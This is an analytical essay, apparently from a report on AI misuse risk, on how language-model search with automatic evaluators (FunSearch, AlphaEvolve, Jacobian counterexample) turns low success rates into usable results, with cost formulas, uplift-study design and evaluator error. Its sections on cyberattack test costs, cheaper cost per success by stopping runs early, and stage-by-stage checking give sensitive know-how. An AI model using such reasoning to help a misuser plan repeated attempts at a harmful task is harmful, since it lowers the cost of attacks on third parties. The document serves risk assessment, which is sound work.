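Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report published a year after the system's launch, describes uses well beyond mathematics. The system improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In a planning problem for electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. The report describes successes without counting failed projects, so readers can't tell from it how often the method works, but it does show that many practical fields have evaluators good enough for this kind of search.

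Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers on July 9, 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that the customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Google's service sends candidate programs to the customer's computer, which runs them and sends back the scores. The evaluator can run anywhere, and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory it ran on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Google prohibits malicious uses, but the customer can keep the evaluator, which defines what counts as success, on a private machine.

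Some customers report how many candidates they needed. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 over three weeks, or about one every five minutes, and doubled the speed of a large training process. The retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts by over 5% in 200 rounds. FunSearch used about two million programs to find one of its admissible sets. One team could run a search of a few hundred candidates even if each evaluation took several minutes.

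A person can run such a search without Google's service. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* names three similar open-source systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. The general method is public, and users have always had to supply the evaluator themselves. Other systems can also match some of the results. X-evolve, for example, matched FunSearch's 2023 results on cap sets, but this is little evidence of how open-source versions compare with AlphaEvolve on its hardest problems.

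### Is "mostly wrong" still true?

Formal proofs, which FunSearch's designers left out of its scope, have since become one of the strongest examples of generation with an automatic check. The evaluator is a *proof checker*, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how many earlier attempts failed. The checker can also accept the smaller statements within a long proof one by one, which provides some of the partial credit that seemed to be missing in 2023.

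In an early case from the 67-problem study, AlphaEvolve found a new construction of a Kakeya set in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, proved a formula for the set's size, and another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand. A proof checker makes checking easy only after someone has translated the proof into its language, which can be hard.

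By late 2026, much stronger models were producing proofs of major results. On November 24, OpenAI released a paper, written mainly by an unreleased model, whose central theorem is that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that for very large *n*, the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices grows roughly as n^2.25. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-step procedure repeatedly gives about n^2.79. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof belongs to the same collection as the results on the Kakeya and local smoothing problems that OpenAI released in October. Each result came with a proof that a computer had partly checked.

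OpenAI's paper on the exponent does not settle the 4 by 4 case. Its lower bound for *n* by *n* matrices is n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which for *n* = 4 means at least 12, far below 48.

OpenAI's collection also allows a rough estimate of how often such a model succeeds. The model received about 4,000 research questions over the whole evaluation, and the collection holds 730 manuscripts in 375 series, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核*, 2026). If each series answers one question, about 9% of the questions led to a result that OpenAI included. The actual rate could differ, because a series might cover several questions and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. Each included result took about three hours of computing on average, not counting time spent on the other questions.

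About 42% of the main results in the collection have formal versions. For the rest, someone still has to read the argument. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers. Even in mathematics, therefore, a strong generator can produce candidates faster than people can check them.

Whether the description "mostly wrong" fits thus depends on the task as well as the model. By 2025 it no longer fit work on familiar material. When the four mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result whose best case is a bell curve, it produced the bell curve at once or within two rounds. On open research questions, even OpenAI's 2026 model seems to have failed more often than it succeeded. The description also fits small, cheap models on hard problems, such as Codey in FunSearch.

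If a harmful task is well documented, one of the strongest models may get it right on the first attempt, unless safeguards prevent it from answering. When the first answer is right, the user gains little from an evaluator. Filtering outputs with an evaluator helps most when the model is weaker or the task is close to the limit of what it can do.

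## How much came from the model, the evaluator and the people?

A successful search combines a language model, an evaluator and people who set up the problem, so its success does not show how much the model contributed. The model's importance for misuse depends on how much more it helps than other sources of candidate solutions, such as random changes, a conventional solver or the user's own ideas.

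One way to measure uplift is to compare two groups, or *arms*, as in a drug trial. Both arms have the same evaluator and the same budget, but only one has the model. If 90 people in 100 succeed without the model and 95 succeed with it, the uplift is only 5 in 100, even though the 95 looks alarming on its own. If 5 succeeded without the model and 95 with it, the uplift would be 90 in 100, which would be a strong reason for concern.

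The published tests of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are less complete than such a trial. In most of them, researchers replaced or removed one part of the system and compared the results.

### Searching without a language model

FunSearch's team tried replacing Codey with random mutation in the search for the full admissible set I(15,10), which Codey had found in two of five runs. The mutations inserted arithmetic operations at random places in a program, deleted some and swapped others. This search got stuck at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003, even after generating more than 50 million programs, compared with two million for Codey.

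The random version still did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected, which they take as a sign of how much the skeleton and the search loop contribute. It also had help that an ordinary user would lack, because the team adjusted the mutations so that they could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even then, the team kept finding operations it had left out.

A conventional solver is a stronger comparison. A SAT solver looks for values of many true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions, and the search for an admissible set can be written as such a problem. For each size of set, the team ran 1,024 copies of a leading solver for at least 50 hours each. They also tried adding conditions that earlier researchers had worked out by hand from smaller cases. The comparable version of FunSearch used the symmetry that the team had noticed in one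 of FunSearch's programs.

| Method | I(9,5) | I(10,6) | I(11,7) | I(12,7) | I(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | found | no | no | no | no |
| FunSearch alone | found | found | found | found | no |
| Solver with handmade conditions | found | found | found | no | no |
| FunSearch with symmetry | found | found | found | found | found |

The solver had plenty of computing time, at least 51,200 hours for each size. By the team's estimate, a FunSearch experiment on I(15,10) takes about 7,700 hours of evaluation and 720 hours on graphics processors. However, the model provided no uplift on the smallest set, because the solver also found that set.

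On some packing problems, conventional solvers did better than AlphaEvolve. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote the problems as systems of equations and inequalities and gave them to two general-purpose solvers. One problem was to fit 32 circles into a square of side 1 with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.93794, and the solvers reached 2.93957. They also packed 11 and 12 hexagons into slightly smaller hexagons than AlphaEvolve had. Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells one of the solvers, but the team checked these packings with the AlphaEvolve study's own validation code. This is close to the arm without a model, because it used the same evaluator with a different source of candidates.

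Berthold and colleagues used their expertise to state the problems and left the search to the solvers. The circle problem needed only textbook definitions, while the hexagon problem needed some graduate-level knowledge of optimization. They also mention an attempt to reproduce AlphaEvolve's circle packing with the open-source system OpenEvolve, in which the language model eventually wrote a program that called a conventional optimizer. This adds little for an expert who would have used an optimizer anyway, but it could add a lot for someone who didn't know such a tool existed.

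*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports a broader comparison, in which a classical solver scored 0.797 on average and the best model answering in one attempt scored 0.651. The strongest systems that let a model revise its work beat the solver on more than half of the test problems, but they returned valid solutions less often. Someone with an evaluator can discard the invalid solutions, run the solver as well, and keep whichever answer is better. The model then provides uplift on the problems where it beats the solver, and the only loss on the others is the money spent running it.

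### A counterexample that was easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture is a much clearer case of a model finding something that other methods had missed. The conjecture is that if a map is given by polynomial formulas and a certain determinant, the Jacobian, is a nonzero constant, then the map can be reversed, so no two points land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

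The counterexample is a map in three variables, and checking it takes two steps. The first is to compute the determinant, which is −2. The second is to check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone with algebra software could have run this evaluator long before 2026, but they had no good candidate to run it on.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all vanish, but the polynomials have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total.

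There are alternatives to a language model besides brute force. Tao's post rebuilds the counterexample from a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. A mathematician could have started from this idea, but the published explanation came only after the counterexample.

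People also contributed to the discovery. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which confirmed the result with a proof checker, notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The prompts were not public when Monash Lens covered the story, so outsiders could not tell how much guidance the model had received. The case is strong evidence that a model can supply missing candidates when they are easy to check, but it doesn't show how often models succeed.

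### How good does the model have to be?

How much the model matters depends on the goal. StarCoder, which has 15 billion parameters, never completed I(15,10), but someone who only needed to beat the previous growth bound could have used it instead of Codey.

AlphaEvolve's users made a similar comparison on an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted mirror images of itself. They compared a leading model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token (a token is a word or part of a word). The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, so its total cost was roughly a tenth as much if the calls were of similar length. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that the most economical way to beat the published bound was to run the cheaper model many times, for a total of a few dollars.

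The cheap model did less well on Nikodym sets, a harder problem, and never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheaper ones. The four mathematicians suggest that a weaker model adds variety, even though its ideas are worse on average. The search can benefit from this variety because the evaluator discards the bad ideas.

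Results from two other systems suggest that the choice of model can matter less than the setup. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite planning problems so that conventional solvers can handle them faster. It beat the best earlier methods on both test problems with each of three models, none of which was consistently ahead. Removing the feedback from the solver, or the memory of earlier attempts, clearly made the results worse. However, every version used a language model, so the test shows only that these three were interchangeable. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) argues that small open models can help to set records, and reports results close to AlphaEvolve's on several tasks. It can also train the model during the search, so the small model may improve along the way.

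A weak model can therefore be enough when the user has a good evaluator and the problem is not too hard. This makes it risky to call a model safe just because it scores well below the strongest one. It also changes the control arm of an uplift study, because people without the new model may still have a free, older one. If the older model can already do the job with the same evaluator, the new model adds little, even if it succeeds far more often on a single attempt. A stronger model adds the most on problems like the Nikodym sets, where more attempts with the weaker one did not help.

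### How much does the search loop add?

FunSearch's team also removed parts of the search loop and its setup, one at a time, and ran each reduced version five times on I(15,10).

- Without the skeleton's ranking function, the model had to write a program that listed all the possible vectors in order.
- Without evolution, the model received the original prompt every time, and the evaluator only picked out the best program.
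- With a single island, the programs in the population were less varied.
- With one earlier program in each prompt instead of two, the model could not combine ideas from different programs.

The complete system found the full set twice, the version with one program per prompt found it once, and the other three versions never did. These counts are too small to prove much, since a method that works 40% of the time will fail five times in a row in about 8% of cases. The average size of the sets is more informative, and removing the skeleton or evolution reduced it most.

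Later experiments make evolution look less important. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the open-source system ShinkaEvolve with plain sampling, which asks a model for many programs and keeps the best. The comparison used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, a budget of $20 per problem and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A slightly more complex method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six. Neither of these simpler methods uses scores to decide what the model sees.

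This result calls for caution. The simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models from the same family and was run only once per problem because of the cost. On the problem of arranging spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods 438, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. But the pattern also appeared outside mathematics. With 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

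The difference in models may explain why plain sampling did so much better here than in FunSearch's test. There, Codey wrote short ranking functions that improved through many small changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete search program in one attempt, often with a conventional optimizer inside it, which leaves less for evolution to improve.

Other studies found that the design of the loop does matter on some problems. *AdaEvolve* (2026), a system that adapts its search as it runs, made its largest gains on problems with many mediocre answers that small changes cannot improve. Systems with fixed rules often stopped improving early on these problems. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) found that hiding the numerical scores from the model made little difference as long as the prompt still contained the best programs. The evaluator thus contributed to the prompt mainly by selecting good examples, which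 the model could learn from without knowing how good they were.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 search runs with four systems and traced each winning program back to the start of its run. The chain typically had only four to six steps, although every run had 100 rounds, so most of the search went into branches that did not lead to the winning program. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

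Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from partway through mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard statistical method. The tuning used one model call to identify the settings, then 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. On these problems, the model mainly contributed a well-structured program, and much of the later search was adjustment that conventional software can do with the same evaluator.

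A misuser may therefore not need a system as elaborate as AlphaEvolve. The simple methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested each fit in one Python file. Restricting access to an advanced search system would do little to stop someone who has an adequate model, a good evaluator and a problem on which plain sampling works.

### What the people contribute

Users decide how to state the problem, which program to start from, what advice to include in the prompt and how to score the results. The four mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems found that it always did much better for an expert on the particular problem than for someone else, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results.

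One of their experiments on Nikodym sets shows how much a small hint can improve AlphaEvolve's results. A Nikodym set is part of a finite plane, which here has *q*² points. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grows like *q* log *q*. The mathematicians then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it matched the target. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this is an increase from about 94,000 points to just over a million.

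The hint was only that a better answer existed, with no method for finding it. Anyone who knows that someone else has succeeded at a task has the same kind of hint. Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used ShinkaEvolve to pack 26 circles into a square. All three runs reached the same high score when the prompt gave the best known result and suggested techniques, but only one of three did when the prompt contained little expert knowledge.

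Restating the problem can help more than searching for better solutions. On an inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods had all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and allowed a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching under the old one had. People came up with the new formulation, since these systems don't change the formulation themselves.

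The evaluator needs similar care. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than the obvious score, the number that touch, which gives no credit for cylinders that almost do. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, warns that without a smooth score the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

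Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how much work this takes. Over three months, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, an average of over 200 each. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. More often they started a short one, saw what was wrong with the goal they had set, and tried again with a revised goal. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, because the users were still working out what to ask for.

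In one exchange, a participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. AlphaEvolve made no progress because the score didn't show whether it was getting closer. The participant considered giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but pointed out that a 99% solution can look very different from a complete one. A member of Google's team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Choosing such a score requires knowledge of both the mathematics and the search system.

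A user who can't frame the problem or write a suitable evaluator will therefore gain less from the same model. A misuse assessment that assumes an expert user with a finished evaluator may overstate what most people could do. The study can't show how far a novice would get, because its participants were university faculty and senior researchers who could ask the AlphaEvolve team for help.

However, language models are starting to take over some of this work. The version of AlphaEvolve in the study included an assistant that turned a short description into a starting program and an evaluator. A second model looked for common loopholes. Some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code, and one said they "would have never really gotten anywhere" if they'd had to write it themselves. The assistant's first attempt was often incomplete or wrong, so users still had to recognise when the evaluator was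 measuring the wrong thing.

If researchers give both arms of a study a finished evaluator, they miss this help and measure only the model's value as a source of candidates. To measure the model's full uplift, they would have to ask both arms to build the evaluator and let only one use the model to do it.

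## How does a low success rate become a usable result, and at what cost?

A user who can recognise a correct result can keep trying until the model produces one. The total cost depends on how often attempts succeed, what each attempt costs and how reliable the evaluator is. The *success rate per attempt*, written *p*, is the chance that one attempt gives a correct result. The simplest case assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, that attempts are independent and that the evaluator makes no mistakes.

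### The chance of at least one success

A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

FunSearch found its 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs. Counting each whole run as one try, *p* is one in 35, or about 2.9%. Someone who repeated the search 35 times would have a chance of 1 − (34/35)^35, or about 64%, of finding the set at least once. A 95% chance would take 104 runs.

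These proportions are about the same for any small success rate. If *p* is one in *n*, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in *n* tries and about 95% in 3*n*. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand tries will probably succeed within a thousand, and almost certainly within five thousand.

The success rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only 4 successes in 140 runs. A 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 0.8% to 7%, so the average number of runs needed for one success could be anywhere from 14 to 130.

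### The average cost of a success

Let E be the average number of tries up to and including the first success. The user always makes the first try. With probability 1 − p it fails, which leaves the user where they started, with another E tries to expect. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If generating a candidate costs *g* and checking it costs *c*, then

expected cost per success = (g + c) / p

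In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use the same formula without a separate term for checking. The cost is infinite when a model never succeeds. They compare the cost of the cheapest model for each problem with the fee of a human expert, assuming the expert is nearly always right. This resembles a test for uplift, since a model that costs more than the expert adds nothing for someone who can hire one. For a harmful task, however, the fee is too low a benchmark, because experts may refuse the work or report the person who asked.

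The price of checking outputs can determine which model costs less per success. Suppose a weak model costs 5 cents per try and succeeds 1% of the time, while a strong one costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time. If checking is free, a success costs $5 on average with the weak model and $10 with the strong one. If each check costs $20, a success costs $2,005 with the weak model and $210 with the strong one. A person therefore has a strong reason to seek out the best model when checks are expensive, but may have little reason to when they are free.

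In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* reported a case in which a cheaper model, given more tries, solved more problems for less money than two more expensive models. It used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects that come with automatic tests. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the problems with five tries at each, for $10.80 in total. With one try per problem, GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These costs include only the models' fees, so the comparison applies where running the tests costs almost nothing.

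### What two security tests cost

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report cost as well as success rates. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, divides the total cost of all runs by the number that succeed. The paper gives figures for a leading model on two of the company's test tasks. The last column below adds the budget needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, calculated with the formula above.

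| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a cryptographic mistake | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | about $670 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | about $2,850 |

The task with the higher success rate costs over four times as much per success, so ranking the two by success rate would mislead anyone concerned about cost. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a task as "practically solved" when a slim chance of success comes at a manageable cost. It doesn't state how many runs it used to calculate each rate. Such evaluations typically use a few dozen or a hundred runs, so both rates probably reflect only a handful of successes, and the costs are rough estimates.

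Irregular intends the metric for attackers with limited resources who can choose among many targets, try again after a failure and make do with an occasional success. Irregular excludes skilled groups, often working for a state, that attack one particular live system. A failed attempt there can alert the defenders, close off the route of attack or have legal and political consequences. These groups need a high chance of success within a few attempts, and a low average cost is little help if an early failure ends the operation.

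The figures are only a guide, even for the attackers they cover. An attacker may pay more per success if they can't reproduce Irregular's test setup, or less if they have invested in better tools. Live systems also have active defences and monitoring, which can lower the success rate and raise the cost of each try.

The runs that succeeded were much cheaper than the average, at $2.87 and $7.15, because the model stops once it reaches the goal, while a failing run often continues to its limit. The price of a success also has to include the failed runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's own search for software flaws. A thousand runs cost almost $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw in one operating system cost under $50, but that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because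 nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the expected cost per success depends on what the user would accept as a success. It is close to $20,000 for someone who needed that particular flaw and hundreds of dollars for someone who could use any of the findings.

Because successful runs cost little, a user might also save money by stopping runs early. On the network task, failed runs cost about $41.60 on average. If every successful run cost less than $15, a user who stopped each run at $15 would pay about $350 per success instead of $965. Irregular doesn't publish the distribution of run costs, so the actual saving is unknown. It also warns that with a fixed limit on each run, the results reflect the tester's arbitrary choice of limit as well as the model's ability.

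### When the check makes mistakes

Some evaluators let wrong candidates through, for instance because their tests cover too few cases. The *false acceptance rate*, written *f*, is the share of wrong candidates that pass. If the evaluator never rejects a correct candidate, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a model with a 1% success rate produces 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. An evaluator with a false acceptance rate of 1% passes the 100 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones. If its false acceptance rate is 10%, it passes 990 wrong ones.

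An evaluator that seems fairly good can thus leave the user with mostly wrong answers. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong depends on how *f*, the rate at which the evaluator passes wrong candidates, compares with *p*, the model's success rate. When the two are equal and small, about half of the accepted candidates are wrong. If a model succeeds once in a million tries, the evaluator must therefore pass fewer than one in a million wrong candidates for most of the accepted ones to be right.

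More tries do not solve this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a user who makes *N* tries and then picks one of the accepted candidates at random. The chance of ending up with a correct one is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, multiplied by the chance that the evaluator accepts anything at all. With a success rate of 1%, it works out as follows:

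| False acceptance rate | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | Chance of a correct pick after 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The three evaluators look fairly similar after ten tries, because they have usually accepted little or nothing, but after a thousand tries the result depends almost entirely on which evaluator is used.

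*Large Language Monkeys* reports an example of this ceiling. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of them within 100 tries and to 98.4% within 10,000. But methods that picked an answer without an exact check, such as majority voting and scoring by another model, improved at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

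A success that comes late also deserves less trust than one that comes early. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier had accepted one answer and rejected another. Human experts then checked a sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. This happens because a string of failures suggests a low success rate on that problem, and the lower the success rate, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even if the verifier is no worse on hard problems.

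A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar examined eight language models used as judges of mathematical answers and found that at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one barely raised the final success rate on those problems. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised the rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

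However, even a poor evaluator is useful as a quick first check if the user also has a reliable but expensive test. Suppose that test costs $500, while generating and quickly checking a candidate costs 10 cents. Without the quick check, a user with a 1% success rate would need about 100 expensive tests to find a correct candidate, at a cost of $50,000. If the quick check wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect candidates, the user needs about 11 expensive tests for each correct one and pays about $5,500 in total. If it wrongly accepts only 1%, the user needs two expensive tests on average and pays about $1,000.

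An evaluator can also reject correct candidates. If it rejects half of them, the user needs twice as many tries, which is a small loss when more tries are easy to make. These rejections matter more when the user has only one try. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent on real software problems, the agent solved 32.5% in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a fallible evaluator had to approve the result, because the evaluator rejected some correct work and the agent had no second attempt.

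### Tasks with several stages

Many tasks have several stages that must all work. Suppose a task has five and the model gets each right one time in ten. With no checks between stages, a single pass through all five succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000.

A user who can check every stage can repeat each one until it works, keep the result and move on to the next. Each stage takes ten attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 50. For a 95% chance of finishing, the user would need to allow for 89. The model is still as unreliable as before, and it would almost certainly score zero on a test that counted only complete passes.

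Now suppose that four of the stages have their own checks, but nobody can tell whether the remaining one worked until the whole is finished. The four checkable stages take about 40 attempts. The user then runs full trials, each with a new candidate for the uncheckable stage, and needs about ten of them. With more such stages, the number of full trials multiplies by ten each time:

| Stages uncheckable until the end | Attempts at the checkable stages | Full trials |
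|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 100,000 |

If an attempt at a stage costs $1 and a full trial costs $1,000, the total is about $1,000 when the user can check every stage, $10,000 when one stage can't be checked and $100,000 when two can't. These figures assume that the user can reuse the finished stages in every trial. If changing the uncheckable stage means redoing the other four, ten trials take about 400 attempts at those stages instead of 40. An assessor estimating what a person could do with an unreliable model therefore needs to know which stages that person could check separately, as well as how often the model completes the whole task.

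*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case of correcting errors stage by stage. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. A model that was right 99.99% of the time on each move would have practically no chance of making every move correctly on its own. The system sampled several answers for each move, chose among them by vote, and finished without an error. Most of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, since few moves needed more. In the five-stage example, where the model is wrong nine times in ten, voting would usually fail, and the user would need a way to test the answers.

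A score that measures partial progress can serve the same purpose as the checks between stages. Suppose a new record takes five improvements in a row, and each program has a one in a thousand chance of making the next one. A search that keeps each improvement needs about 5,000 programs on average. If the score registered only the finished record, a single program would have to make all five improvements at once, which happens once in 10^15 programs. Real searches don't progress this regularly, but FunSearch's scores helped it in the same way.

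### Where the formulas mislead

Success rates differ from problem to problem, and an average hides this. A model that scores 10% may have a one in ten chance on every problem, or it may always solve one problem in ten and never solve the rest. In the first case, a problem takes ten tries on average, but in the second, no number of tries will solve the other nine.

Actual results tend to fall between these extremes. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Based on the measured rate for each problem, ten tries would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* shows a similar gap on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, beating the best single-attempt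 result of the time, 43%. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

A very low success rate can still be enough for someone with a large budget. The same Llama model eventually got the right final answer to 126 of the 128 problems, so most of the 44 hard ones had a success rate that was tiny but above zero. By contrast, all eight models in the older Pythia family failed every programming-contest problem in the study, even with 10,000 tries at each. That many failures put a low upper bound on *p*, but they don't prove that it is zero.

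Switching to another model gives limited help because models tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B, the correlation between their success rates across the mathematics problems was 0.80. Splitting the tries between them raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five points expected if their failures were independent. All 175 AI systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of 500 real software problems.

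The formulas also assume that *p* is constant. It was in *Large Language Monkeys*, because every attempt at a problem began from the same prompt and the model saw none of its earlier answers. In a search loop, *p* changes because the programs in the prompt keep changing, so nobody can calculate from the success rate of FunSearch's first thousand programs when it will beat the record. The cap set calculation avoids this problem by counting whole runs, each of which starts afresh.

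### Falling prices

An expected cost per success goes out of date as models become cheaper. The research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

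If the cost of Irregular's network task fell at the same rate, it would drop from $965 to about $74 in a year. That may be too fast, because the decline slows from 66% a quarter just after some model first reaches a given score to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much less dramatic decline, using the prices that AI companies post. Adjusted for model quality, these prices fell by roughly half each year over 2025 and 2026, but the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly finds that this OpenAI model was slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but that its average cost per success was similar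 or slightly higher.

Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can reach a fixed standard, which is closer to the situation of a misuser who has one task in mind and can choose between models. Zhu's cost per task better reflects what customers pay as they move to newer models that do more reasoning.

Neither trend makes a physical experiment cheaper. In the earlier example of a weak model with a $20 check, generating a candidate costs 5 cents. If generation were free, the cost per success would drop only from $2,005 to $2,000. A higher success rate would save far more, because each failure avoided also saves a $20 check.

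## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

Someone who sends a model the same question many times can treat the evaluator's false acceptance rate as roughly fixed. But in a search loop the rate can rise, because the loop favours candidates that score well, and a scoring mistake can raise a candidate's score just as a real improvement can.

Part of the problem comes from picking the best of many candidates. Suppose a simulator's score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. For a candidate picked at random, the error is zero on average. But if you pick the top scorer among a thousand, half of its lead over the typical candidate is error on average, because candidates whose errors raise their scores are more likely to be picked. If the errors spread twice as widely as the true quality, the share is four-fifths. Trying more candidates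 makes the lead larger but doesn't change these shares.

A search loop builds on the programs that score highest. If FunSearch's evaluator had wrongly given one program an extra point, that program and its descendants would soon have filled nearly all the prompts on its island, and the resets could have copied it to other islands. The cap set search avoided this because its evaluator checks each set exactly.

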